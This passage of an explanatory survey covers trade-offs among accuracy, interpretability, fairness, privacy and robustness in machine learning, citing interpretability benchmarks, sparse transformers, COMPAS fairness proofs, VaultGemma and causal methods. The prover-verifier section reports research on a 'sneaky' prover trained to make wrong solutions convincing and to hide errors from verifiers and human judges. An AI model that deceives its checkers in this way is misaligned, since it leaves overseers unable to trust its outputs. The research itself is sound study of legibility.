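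The benchmark compared interpretability only between models of the same type, so it does not show whether, for example, a formula is more interpretable than a tree. It counted the branching points and endpoints in trees and the variables with non-zero weights in linear models. It limited ordinary trees to six levels of questions, which still allows up to 64 endpoints.

An earlier comparison, described in INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, set a much stricter limit on model complexity. It accepted only simple models, such as small trees and short sets of rules, on the grounds that people can comprehend about seven rules or nodes at most. The tests covered nearly 100 datasets in areas such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. According to the article, for almost 70% of the datasets, a more explainable model could replace a black-box one without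 loss of accuracy.

The academic study behind the article supports a weaker claim. On 69% of its 90 datasets, the best black-box model scored higher than the best small model. The difference was small on most datasets and very large on a few. The article's figure can be right only if small losses count as no loss. Some lenders might accept that, but a lender would still have to test both kinds of model to find out whether the difference is very large on its own data. The limit of seven also rules out most explainable boosting machines, so the study may overstate the loss of accuracy for anyone willing to read a longer model.

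### Whether people understood the models

These comparisons classify models as interpretable based on their form. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) also tested whether people understood the models. It used two public datasets. One covers 1,044 Portuguese school pupils, and the models predicted who would fail, so that a school could offer tutoring. The other covers 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, and the models predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000, to help tax assessors decide where to send inspectors.

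On overall accuracy, the best black-box and interpretable models were within one percentage point of each other in both tasks. The researchers also assumed that the school could tutor only a quarter of its pupils and that assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they checked what share of the cases in each model's top quarter were correct. For pupils, the best models of each kind tied at 77%. For houses, XGBoost reached 85% and the best interpretable model 78%, so in every 1,000 inspections, assessors using XGBoost would visit about 70 more houses that really were above the threshold. The trade-off for houses was therefore almost absent in overall accuracy but substantial in the top quarter.

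The researchers then recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person used one interpretable and one black-box model, and for each received a description and a list of its most important inputs. People with a decision tree also saw its diagram, those with a linear model saw its formula, and some with a black-box model saw SHAP explanations. Participants had to predict the model's output for a pupil or a house and identify the input that most influenced the model's output overall.

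Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between interpretable and black-box models on either task. Participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed the top question was the most important, even when it was not. The researchers suspect that extra information about a model can overload people.

The black-box model in the survey was a random forest. On houses its top quarter was 78% correct, the same as the decision tree's. No participant used XGBoost, the model responsible for the seven-point gap, so the survey did not test whether people could understand the most accurate model equally well. Some participants also misread the second task and named the input that mattered most for one particular pupil or house. Predicting a model's output is also easier than finding a flaw in how it works, and finding flaws is one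 of the main reasons for wanting an interpretable model. Still, the survey is good evidence that a model's form does not guarantee that people will understand it.

### Images and the information that bypasses concepts

People cannot understand rules about single pixels, so some image models work in two steps. The first recognises concepts that people have named, such as whiskers or a tail, and the second uses only those concepts to decide whether the image shows a cat. Such models tend to be less accurate than ordinary neural networks because a list of concepts rarely covers everything relevant in an image. Many designers therefore add a bypass that sends further information from the image directly to the second step. This restores accuracy, but people cannot interpret the information that goes through the bypass.

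Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured how much models depend on the bypass. They ran each model twice on every image, once normally and once with the bypass carrying no information about that image. Their score is the percentage of images for which the prediction stayed the same, so a higher score means less dependence on the bypass.

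Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the concepts contained all the necessary information and some of the models could have ignored the bypass. A model can therefore display a list of concepts while much of its decision depends on something else.

The researchers then penalised models during training for relying on the bypass. In one comparison on photographs of celebrities, a model trained with the penalty was right 84.75% of the time, against 84.94% without it. When predicting whether a person was young, the penalised model gave large weights to readable concepts such as grey hair, whereas many of the other model's largest weights belonged to the bypass. Both accuracy figures come from the most accurate version of each model, so the 0.19-point difference does not show how much accuracy would be lost by closing the bypass completely. A larger penalty can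 reduce reliance on the bypass further, but it also lowers accuracy more.

Interpretability reduced accuracy much more when the second step was too simple for the task. In one test, models had to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the digits. Models with a linear second step could be accurate or independent of the bypass, but not both. A linear step adds up a weight for each concept and compares the total with a threshold, so it cannot express a rule such as "exactly one of these two concepts is present". If each concept alone is enough to pass the threshold, the two together will also pass it. These models used the bypass for the combinations that the linear step could not express.

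Models with a neural network as their second step were accurate without the bypass, but people could not follow that network. Debot and Marra changed how one rule-based model learned its rules, and it then became nearly perfectly accurate while hardly relying on the bypass. On this task, much of the measured loss in accuracy came from how particular models were designed, and a better design removed it.

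The score covers only the second step. In all these models, an ordinary neural network still recognises the concepts, and nobody can readily follow how it gets from pixels to "grey hair".

### Language models with simpler internal structure

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. Nearly all of their connections are active, and a single unit is often involved in many unrelated tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI, setting all but the largest connection weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained.

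They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level, leaving what is called a circuit. They measured interpretability by the number of connections in the circuit, averaged over the tasks. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

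Some circuits were small enough to explain completely, such as the one for quotation marks, which has nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later part of the model finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and tests confirmed it. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes.

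The main drawback of sparse models is the extra computing power they need. Gao and colleagues report that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much, for both training and use, as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser made it less capable. Making it larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improved both capability and interpretability. However, the researchers could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. An organisation choosing a language model today would therefore give up a great deal of capability for this kind of interpretability.

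The number of connections is also an imperfect measure of interpretability. The researchers acknowledge that a compact circuit is not necessarily understandable, and they needed about a day to work out each of the three circuits they studied closely. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks at individual weights instead and reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, unlike those in ordinary models.

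Training directly for a measure of interpretability can also make a model harder to read and worsen its predictions. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes language models with 125 million weights whose units were trained to respond in a clear-cut way. When training pushed too hard for this, some units gave the same response to every input, which met the requirement but made them useless. Requiring each unit's response to vary restored both readability and the quality of the models' predictions. The experiments used only one training run per model, so it is uncertain how reliably this remedy works.

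### Written solutions that others can check

People who use a language model often care more about whether they can check its answer than about how it works internally. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call a solution legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check. They trained a model only to give correct answers to school mathematics problems and found that people with limited time had difficulty judging its solutions.

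They then trained two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether solutions were correct. A larger model, the prover, alternated between a "helpful" role, in which it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" role, in which it earned a reward for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. The researchers repeated this over several rounds, so that the verifier became harder to fool.

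As this training progressed, human judges also became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions. They became less accurate at checking the sneaky ones, because the prover had learned to hide its errors better. The training also led to a loss of correct answers, which Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained for legibility solved about 60% of the problems, while the one trained only for correctness solved about 80%.

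Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by training two models. The solver learned only to find correct answers, and the translator learned to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answer. In their experiments, the solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the translator on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained by a method similar to the 2024 one.

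The legibility tax in accuracy almost disappeared, but it is less clear how much more legible the solutions became. Kim and Lee did not test the rewritten solutions on people and observed only that they were shorter and better structured. They also used much weaker models than the 2024 team. They suggest that the original tax may also have arisen because the prover could not reason before writing its solution. If so, letting a single model reason first might remove part of the tax without a translator.

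A translated solution is a kind of post-hoc explanation, so it can show that an answer is correct without revealing how the solver found it. The translator also keeps the solver's answer when it is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. Its training therefore penalised it for making wrong answers convincing.

Developers may not yet have tried very hard to make models legible without losing accuracy. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) examines how well weaker models can follow the reasoning of stronger ones. It found that current differences in legibility are largely side effects of training for other goals. For example, training for efficiency leads some models to write very condensed reasoning. The paper does not settle whether legibility and correctness have to conflict, and suggests rewarding both during training.

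### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is an extreme case because people can confirm that an answer is correct without understanding the model that produced it. If a model writes its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check the proof.

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules from axioms or results already proved. The check does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, so using a proof from an opaque neural network takes no more trust in its author than using one from a human mathematician. People still have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the conjecture they wanted to prove. They need to understand the statement to do this, but they don't need to understand the model, and the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

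This setting doesn't require giving up accuracy for interpretability, because the proof provides the assurance that would otherwise have to come from an interpretable model. A mathematician may still want to know why the conjecture is true, and that requires a proof they can understand.

Few decisions about people can use this approach. No one can prove that a loan applicant will default, because that depends on events that have not happened yet. The lender can test its model on past borrowers without understanding it, but the test measures only how often the model is right, not whether it is right about this applicant. Language models that write software are closer to the mathematical case, if someone can state exactly what the program must do.

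### Measured costs by type of data

The figures below use different units and different meanings of "interpretable", so they do not form a ranking.

| Type of data | Measured cost | Measure of interpretability used |
|---|---|---|
| Table of donor kidneys (Pollack and colleagues) | 1.3 points of accuracy; 9.1% higher average decision cost | Explicit decision rules, which settled 93.5% of cases |
| 55 tables (Miftachov and colleagues) | At most 0.12 points of accuracy; about 1.6 points with five past cases per prediction | Number of past cases that determine a prediction |
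| 216 tables (Billa and colleagues) | No comparison with black-box models; about 100 times the training time for the best small trees | Size of the model, compared only within the same type |
| Nearly 100 tables (INSEAD Knowledge) | Small on most datasets, very large on a few | A limit of about seven rules or nodes |
| Tables of pupils and houses (Bell and colleagues) | Within one point of overall accuracy; seven points among the top quarter of houses | Type of model, plus a test of people's understanding |
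| Photographs of faces (Debot and Marra) | 0.19 points of accuracy in one comparison | Share of predictions that stay the same without the bypass |
| Python code, internal workings of language models (Gao and colleagues) | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power for similar ability | Number of connections in the circuit for a task |
| School mathematics, one model trained for legibility (Kirchner and colleagues) | About 20 points of accuracy | Whether a small model and human judges can check the solution |
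| School mathematics, separate solver and translator (Kim and Lee) | 0.1 points of accuracy | Whether a small model can check the solution |

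## Conflicts involving fairness, privacy and robustness

Demands other than accuracy and interpretability can also conflict. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) draws on published research to list ten interactions between accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency. Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing as expected when conditions change or someone tries to make it fail.

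| Principles | Usual pattern | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and fairness | Trade off | Fairness measures typically lower overall accuracy and never raise it |
| Accuracy and privacy | Trade off | The loss is typically minor overall but can be much greater for under-represented groups |
| Accuracy and explainability | Trade off | Developers can adjust the balance by varying the model's complexity |
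| Fairness and privacy | Trade off | Privacy noise can harm minorities most, though specially built models reduce the effect |
| Transparency against privacy and robustness | Trade off | Published details can help people identify individuals or attack the system, but secrecy is a weak defence |
| Privacy and robustness | Support each other | Some training methods provide both |
| Transparency and explainability | Support each other | Developers who document how a system works can reuse that account when disclosing it |
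| Accuracy and robustness | Depends on context | The kind of robustness and the amount of training data both matter |
| Fairness and robustness | Depends on context | Resisting attacks can widen gaps between groups; ignoring swapped words, such as "he" for "she", can narrow them |
| Fairness and transparency | Depends on context | Disclosure can expose unfairness, but it can also help people exploit the system |

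The catalogue gives the direction of each interaction but rarely its size, and later measurements qualify several of its entries. It also focuses on conflicts between different principles, but one of the best-established trade-offs is between two definitions of the same principle, fairness.

### Two definitions of fairness that cannot both hold

In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of people with that rating went on to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two findings were compatible, and that giving the rating the same meaning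 for both groups made some imbalance in errors unavoidable.

The proof uses four quantities, each measured separately for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to rate high-risk.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly rates high-risk.

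In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. These true positives make up a fraction PPV of everyone it flags, so the number of false positives is the number of true positives times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p differs, FPR must differ too. An invented example with 1,000 people in each group, a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 shows by how much:

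| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 300 | 150 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 200 | 100 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.13 |

Among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are three times as likely as those in group B to get a high-risk rating. The derivation does not depend on how the ratings are produced, so it applies equally to a neural network, a points-based scorecard and a judge. The conflict disappears only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

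In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were the same for both groups, the formula would give black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The real gap was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders. These base rates come from official records, so if the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing.

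The imbalance can lead to unequal sentences. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives people rated high-risk a longer sentence. If that sentence were 12 months longer, people in group A who would not have reoffended would serve 3.2 months more on average than their counterparts in group B, since 12 × (0.40 − 0.13) is about 3.2.

An organisation therefore has to decide which kind of equality to give up. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that an organisation can keep equal PPV and catch the same share of true cases in each group if it accepts unequal false positive rates, as in the table. It can also equalise both error rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but then a high-risk rating no longer means the same thing in both groups.

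*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing a fairness measure according to how the system will be used. If a screening test only leads to further review, missed cases may matter most, which favours equal false negative rates. If a court is deciding whom to detain, a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended, which favours equal false positive rates. If a doctor reads a risk score and applies one threshold to everyone, a given score has to correspond to the same risk in every group.

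The proof rules out exact equality, but approximate equality may be possible. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) describes a method that met four fairness rules at once, with gaps of at most 0.05 between groups, by changing about 6% of the decisions on COMPAS data and 3% on a large set of income data. Accuracy fell even for an idealised benchmark method, so some loss may be unavoidable. A tolerance of 0.05 can also allow a large relative gap. For example, false positive rates of 11% and 7% would pass, although people in one group would be wrongly flagged over one and a half times as often.

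### When a fairness rule costs accuracy

Like a requirement for interpretability, a fairness rule can lower the highest accuracy achievable with the same data but cannot raise it. The size of the loss depends partly on the rule. Suppose a model predicts perfectly for two groups of equal size with base rates of 50% and 25%. Requiring equal error rates does not reduce its accuracy, because it makes no errors. Demographic parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of each group, makes it wrong about at least 12.5% of people. For example, if it flags 50% of both groups, a quarter of the second group are false positives, or 12.5% of everyone.

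Real models are imperfect, so equalising error rates can also reduce accuracy. If nobody can make the model more accurate for the group with the highest error rate, the only way to equalise the rates is to make it less accurate for the other groups.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found that making models fairer reduced accuracy almost not at all in four programmes with limited capacity. A Kansas county wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of going to jail, San Jose had to choose which rental buildings to inspect, and El Salvador's education ministry wanted to help pupils likely to drop out. The fourth case used public data on school crowdfunding appeals. The researchers measured fairness by comparing recall, the share of people in need whom a programme reaches,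 between groups. Without correction, recall in the Kansas programme was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the largest disparity, among the Salvadoran pupils, was 250%.

The researchers then set a separate cut-off score for each group to equalize recall on past data, while keeping the number of places fixed. On later data, the disparities shrank substantially, and the share of places that went to real cases of need changed by no more than one percentage point.

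This is probably because changing the cut-offs only swaps people near the margin, whose predicted needs are similar. Suppose a programme with 500 places takes 50 of them from people with a 40% chance of being in need and gives them to people with a 36% chance. It would reach about two fewer people in need, or 0.4% of its places. The loss would be larger if the model predicted much less well for one group, or if the rule required far more swaps. All four programmes offered help, and the researchers tested only one definition of fairness, so the result may not hold for decisions such as detention or for other definitions such as demographic parity.

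*FAIRPLAI* (2025) reports that fairness rules changed accuracy by at most 0.06 on five datasets, and describes accuracy as stable. But a loss of 0.06 would mean 60 more wrong decisions in every 1,000, which many hospitals or lenders would not consider negligible.

A fairness rule can also fail to make a model fairer. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a widely used tool that adjusts each group's cut-offs after training, in eight evaluations covering areas such as lending, health and education. Where the share of people flagged differed between groups by more than 20 percentage points before the adjustment, the tool reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases. Where the gap was under 5 points, the tool increased it in 3 of 4 cases. The five failures among the large gaps disappeared when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the cut-offs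 on data that the model had not trained on. An organisation should therefore measure the gap reliably before it gives up accuracy to close it.

Better data can improve accuracy and fairness together. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied 26 million US house sales to see how well local governments value homes for property tax. Assessors often know little more than a house's size and age, so their valuations tend to be too close to the local average. If they value a $100,000 house at $150,000 and a $500,000 house at $400,000, the owner of the cheaper house pays tax on 150% of its value and the other owner on 80%. More information about each house and its neighbourhood corrects both errors.

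In the researchers' simulated valuation models, gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Many assessors use methods so far from the best available that they can improve both before facing a trade-off. Property tax is also a favourable case, because fairness here means taxing each home in proportion to its market value, which a perfectly accurate valuation achieves by definition.

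Explainability also matters here. In a 2019 survey cited by Smith and colleagues, only 16% of assessors' offices used statistical valuation models, and about a quarter of respondents said the difficulty of explaining such models to taxpayers was an obstacle. Some offices may therefore be keeping a less accurate and less fair method because it is easier to explain.

### Privacy noise and small groups

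Removing names from a dataset often fails to protect people, because someone with enough outside information can work out who they are. Differential privacy instead guarantees mathematically that the results of an analysis are almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record is included. Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where the organisation chooses ε (epsilon) and a smaller value gives stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, the limit is about 1.105, so one person's record can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely.

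NIST's *Counting Queries*, a guide from the US standards institute, explains the method using the simplest analysis, a count. Suppose a health service wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. Adding or removing one patient changes the true count by at most 1. The service adds a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. The distribution's scale is 1 divided by epsilon, so at an epsilon of 0.1 the scale is 10 and the standard deviation of the noise is √2 × 10, or about 14.

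The noise is the same size whatever the count. For a disease that affects 10,000 patients, an error of 14 patients is 0.14% of the total and hardly matters. For one that affects 50, it is 28%, and the published figure could easily be 36 or 64. The service cannot avoid this by publishing many noisy counts for readers to average, because each count reveals a little more about the patients and uses up part of a fixed privacy budget.

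Small groups therefore lose the most accuracy, and they are often the groups that fairness rules are meant to protect. A health service that used noisy counts to plan clinics would plan well for common conditions but badly for rare ones. Sanderson and colleagues describe the same pattern in trained models, where privacy noise can reduce accuracy much more for under-represented groups than overall. NIST (2025) warns that small groups may even need extra noise, because their members stand out more. It offers no general formula for balancing privacy with usefulness and says organisations must decide the balance each time they apply the method.

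### Language models trained with differential privacy

Language models can memorise passages from their training data and reproduce them, including personal details. To prevent this, developers can limit how much each example changes the model's weights at each training step and add random noise to the total change. The model still learns patterns that many examples share, but mostly not details found in only one.

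Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights, entirely with differential privacy. The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) gives an epsilon of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The developers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued them word for word or nearly so. They detected no memorisation, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some passages.

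The losses in ability were uneven. VaultGemma scored 46.2% on questions about everyday social situations, against 49.3% for Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size. On trivia questions it scored 11.2% against 39.8%. Trivia depends on particular facts that may appear only a few times in the training data, and noise hides these most effectively. Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so privacy may not account for the whole difference. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's announcement *VaultGemma*, rate the model about as useful overall as non-private models from five years earlier.

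VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each training sequence rather than to each person. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. Someone whose address is on dozens of web pages therefore gets much less protection than someone whose address is on one.

Private training can also make a model's statements less reliable. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write encyclopedia articles and used a program to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, the program found support for 39.5% of claims by VaultGemma, which was trained privately, and 50.4% of claims by Gemma 3, which was not. GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, scored 39.1%, although the Wikipedia articles on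 those topics did not exist when it was trained.

The researchers found that noise spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words. A model that has failed to learn a fact still writes something plausible, which is often wrong. They did not test whether further training could teach private models to express uncertainty, which might reduce the harm without restoring the missing facts.

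In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, going through the data 15 times. Without the noise that differential privacy adds, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass. With a weak privacy guarantee, an epsilon of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each pass. With stronger guarantees, at an epsilon of 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts. Differential privacy cannot distinguish private information from merely rare information. It hides one patient's diagnosis, but it can also hide a treatment for an uncommon disease that only a few documents describe.

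Many organisations would start from an existing model and add noise only when fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on their own records. The losses can still be large. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gives these accuracies for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta:

| Task | No privacy noise | Epsilon of 8 | Epsilon of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news articles by topic | 90.1% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
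| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 79.5% | 48.3% | 46.2% |

Guessing among the three possible answers in the second task would score about 33%. In both tasks, nearly all of the loss in accuracy came from adding any noise at all, and strengthening the privacy guarantee from 8 to 3 lowered accuracy by only about two more points. An organisation that has already accepted the first loss may get considerably more privacy with little further loss.

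Part of the loss of accuracy comes from current methods. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that large models are fragile when noise disturbs all their weights, and that training only a small number of weights reduces the damage. Even with so few weights trained, earlier studies found losses of several points on standard tests. All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so they do not show how much accuracy a leading model would lose.

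### Robustness to adversarial changes

An adversarial change is a deliberate alteration to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a model give the wrong output. Developers can make a model more resistant to these changes by including altered examples in its training data. This can also make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, depending on which patterns it was using.

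Suppose an image classifier has to tell cats from dogs. The shape of the animal's face gives the right answer 90% of the time, and small changes to the pixels do not affect it. The texture of the fur also contains 101 faint patterns, each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of these patterns is right about 98% of the time, so a model trained only for accuracy will rely on them.

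The texture patterns are so faint that an attacker can reverse them with changes nobody would see. If the attacker makes each pattern right only 40% of the time, the majority vote is right in only about 2% of cases, while a model that relies on face shape is still right 90% of the time. Choosing the face-shape model lowers accuracy on unaltered images by eight percentage points but protects against these attacks. With these figures, it makes fewer mistakes overall once attackers alter more than about 8% of the images. Attacks might be that common against a filter that blocks banned pictures, but not against software that sorts a family's photographs.

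Su and colleagues compared 18 image classifiers in 2018 and found that the more accurate ones tended to be less robust. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that robustness may be at odds with accuracy. Sanderson and colleagues concluded from this and similar work that whether training for robustness raises or lowers accuracy depends on the amount of training data. With little data, a flexible model tends to fit coincidences, and training it to ignore small changes in its inputs can make it more accurate. With plenty of data, this correction matters less, and the same training usually lowers accuracy.

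The conflict persists, although researchers now often describe it more broadly. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace it to shortcuts, patterns that predict the outcome only in the setting where the data was collected. For example, a model might learn to predict illness by recognising the scanner of a hospital that treats sicker patients. Discouraging such shortcuts often lowers accuracy in the original setting but makes the model less likely to fail at a different hospital.

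Other kinds of robustness need not reduce accuracy. A model that tolerates wrong labels in its training data will usually be more accurate, since most real data contains some. The effect of robustness on fairness also varies. Training a model to resist attacks can widen the gaps in accuracy between groups, even when each group has the same number of training examples.

### How explanations can leak data or help people game a system

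Explaining a model's prediction can reveal information about the people in its training data. The risk is most obvious when the explanation consists of examples. If a lender's model bases its prediction on the five most similar past borrowers, showing an applicant those five records would explain the decision well but disclose other customers' finances. The applicant might recognise a neighbour even if the names were removed.

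Explanations can leak information about people in the training data even when they contain no records. A model that has memorised an unusual borrower may behave differently for applications that closely resemble that person's. Someone who requests explanations for many slightly different applications could detect this and infer that the borrower was in the training data. Adding noise to the explanations or the model makes this harder but also obscures the relationships that the explanations are supposed to show.

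Details about a model also help people who want to manipulate it. An attacker who knows how an image classifier works can calculate which pixels to change instead of finding them by trial and error. A refused loan applicant who learns that low debts are worth 20 points can repay some debts, which reduces the risk of default. But the applicant could also move the debts for a week to an account the lender cannot see. If many people do this, the scorecard becomes less accurate, and honest applicants lose out to those who know the trick. Sanderson and colleagues therefore accept that an organisation may sometimes have to limit transparency to protect fairness.

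Secrecy is an unreliable defence, however. An attacker can often learn a good deal about a secret model by submitting inputs and recording the outputs, and security specialists have long criticised systems that are safe only if nobody knows how they work. Sanderson and colleagues suggest disclosing more to parties the organisation has more reason to trust, such as an independent auditor. An auditor can check whether a lender's model is fair, but this does not help a refused applicant understand the decision. Sanderson and colleagues describe leaks and gaming as possibilities and do not estimate how often either happens, so an organisation that withholds explanations for these reasons should be able to name the attack it fears.

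### Conflicts as incompatible demands for stability

Repaying a debt changes the applicant's risk of default, whereas hiding it changes only the lender's data. A model that relied only on the causes of default would be harder to game. Binkyte and colleagues extend this distinction between causes and mere correlations to nearly all the conflicts above. They argue that each principle requires a model's behaviour to stay the same under a different kind of change:

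- Fairness requires stability when a protected characteristic, such as age or sex, changes.
- Privacy requires stability when one person's record enters or leaves the training data.
- Robustness requires stability when the setting changes, for example from one hospital to another.
- Explainability requires the output to ignore irrelevant changes and respond predictably to relevant ones.

As developers usually measure accuracy, a model scores higher by using every pattern that predicts the outcome, including patterns that depend on age or on a particular hospital. One view is that trade-offs arise because demands for stability conflict with accuracy or with each other. Many methods make this worse by suppressing useful patterns along with harmful ones. A causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, could let developers block only the harmful patterns.

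The researchers illustrated this with 6,000 simulated hospital patients, some of whom were readmitted within 30 days. In the simulation, age affects readmission through laboratory results, through the patient's type of insurance, and directly. The researchers treated the first route as legitimate and the other two as unfair. Each hospital also leaves a distinctive trace in its measurements that has no effect on readmission.

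They compared five methods. An ordinary model was competitive on accuracy but did worst on fairness, privacy and robustness. Adding noise to every input lowered accuracy, and an attacker could still infer patients' insurance type from other information. A standard fairness penalty weakened the legitimate causal path along with the unfair ones. The model based on the causal graph used only the laboratory results and the hospital's identity, and ranked first on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with partial causal knowledge, trained on data from more hospitals, ranked first on robustness.

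This supports the argument less than it appears to. The researchers acknowledge that they used one artificial world with one set of numbers, and that they gave the causal model the true graph, which nobody has in practice. They defined explainability as the share of the model's behaviour that comes from legitimate inputs, so a model built only from those inputs was bound to get a perfect score. Fairness and privacy both depended on insurance type, so dropping that variable improved both. They tested only one kind of privacy attack and expect that differential privacy might do better against others.

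The causal model was more accurate than the other methods despite using fewer inputs, probably partly because it was the only one that received the hospital's identity directly. The other methods had to rely on the trace the hospital left in the measurements. The researchers point out that including the hospital's identity follows from the causal analysis, but any developer could have added that variable without drawing a causal graph.

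Binkyte and colleagues also resolve some conflicts by changing what accuracy means. They want developers to aim for accuracy that holds up when conditions change, which makes sense for a model that will move between hospitals. But a hospital that will use its model only on its own patients, with its own scanners, may lose accuracy by giving up a shortcut that works reliably there.

Causal knowledge cannot remove the strict trade-offs. The formula for false positive rates holds for any model, causal or not, so equal predictive value and equal error rates remain incompatible whenever base rates differ. A causal graph also doesn't reduce the noise in a differentially private count of 50 patients. Causal knowledge may help more with trained models. Binkyte and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which causal models were better protected against attempts to find out who was in the training data.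 They concede that stronger privacy often reduces usefulness and that some fairness conflicts come from disagreements about values.

The idea is also difficult to apply to real systems. If the graph is wrong, the model will ignore changes that matter or respond to ones that don't. Experts may disagree about the graph, and data alone often cannot settle who is right. Drawing a complete graph for a large language model is impractical, so developers would have to rely on indirect methods, such as training on varied settings, which give weaker guarantees.

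Even a correct graph can show that age affects readmission through both laboratory results and insurance, but not which of these routes is fair. In the simulation, the researchers themselves decided that the first was acceptable and the second was not.

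## Whether a more accurate model leads to better decisions

A model's accuracy describes its outputs, but patients and loan applicants are affected by the decisions people make using those outputs. The philosopher Sina Fazelpour argues in *Disciplining Deliberation* that people too readily treat a trade-off between two properties of a model as a conflict between the values behind them. If an interpretable model is two points less accurate than a black-box one, they may conclude that a hospital must choose between understanding its decisions and making correct ones. Fazelpour gives three reasons why this may not follow: the model may predict a poor substitute for what matters, people combine its output with their own judgement, and its effects unfold over time.

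### Poor substitutes for what matters

Developers can measure a model's accuracy only against a recorded outcome. Nobody records healthcare need directly, so developers have to choose a substitute. In a case that Obermeyer and colleagues described in 2019, the substitute was healthcare spending. Spending was an especially unreliable measure of Black patients' needs, which Fazelpour attributes partly to injustice.

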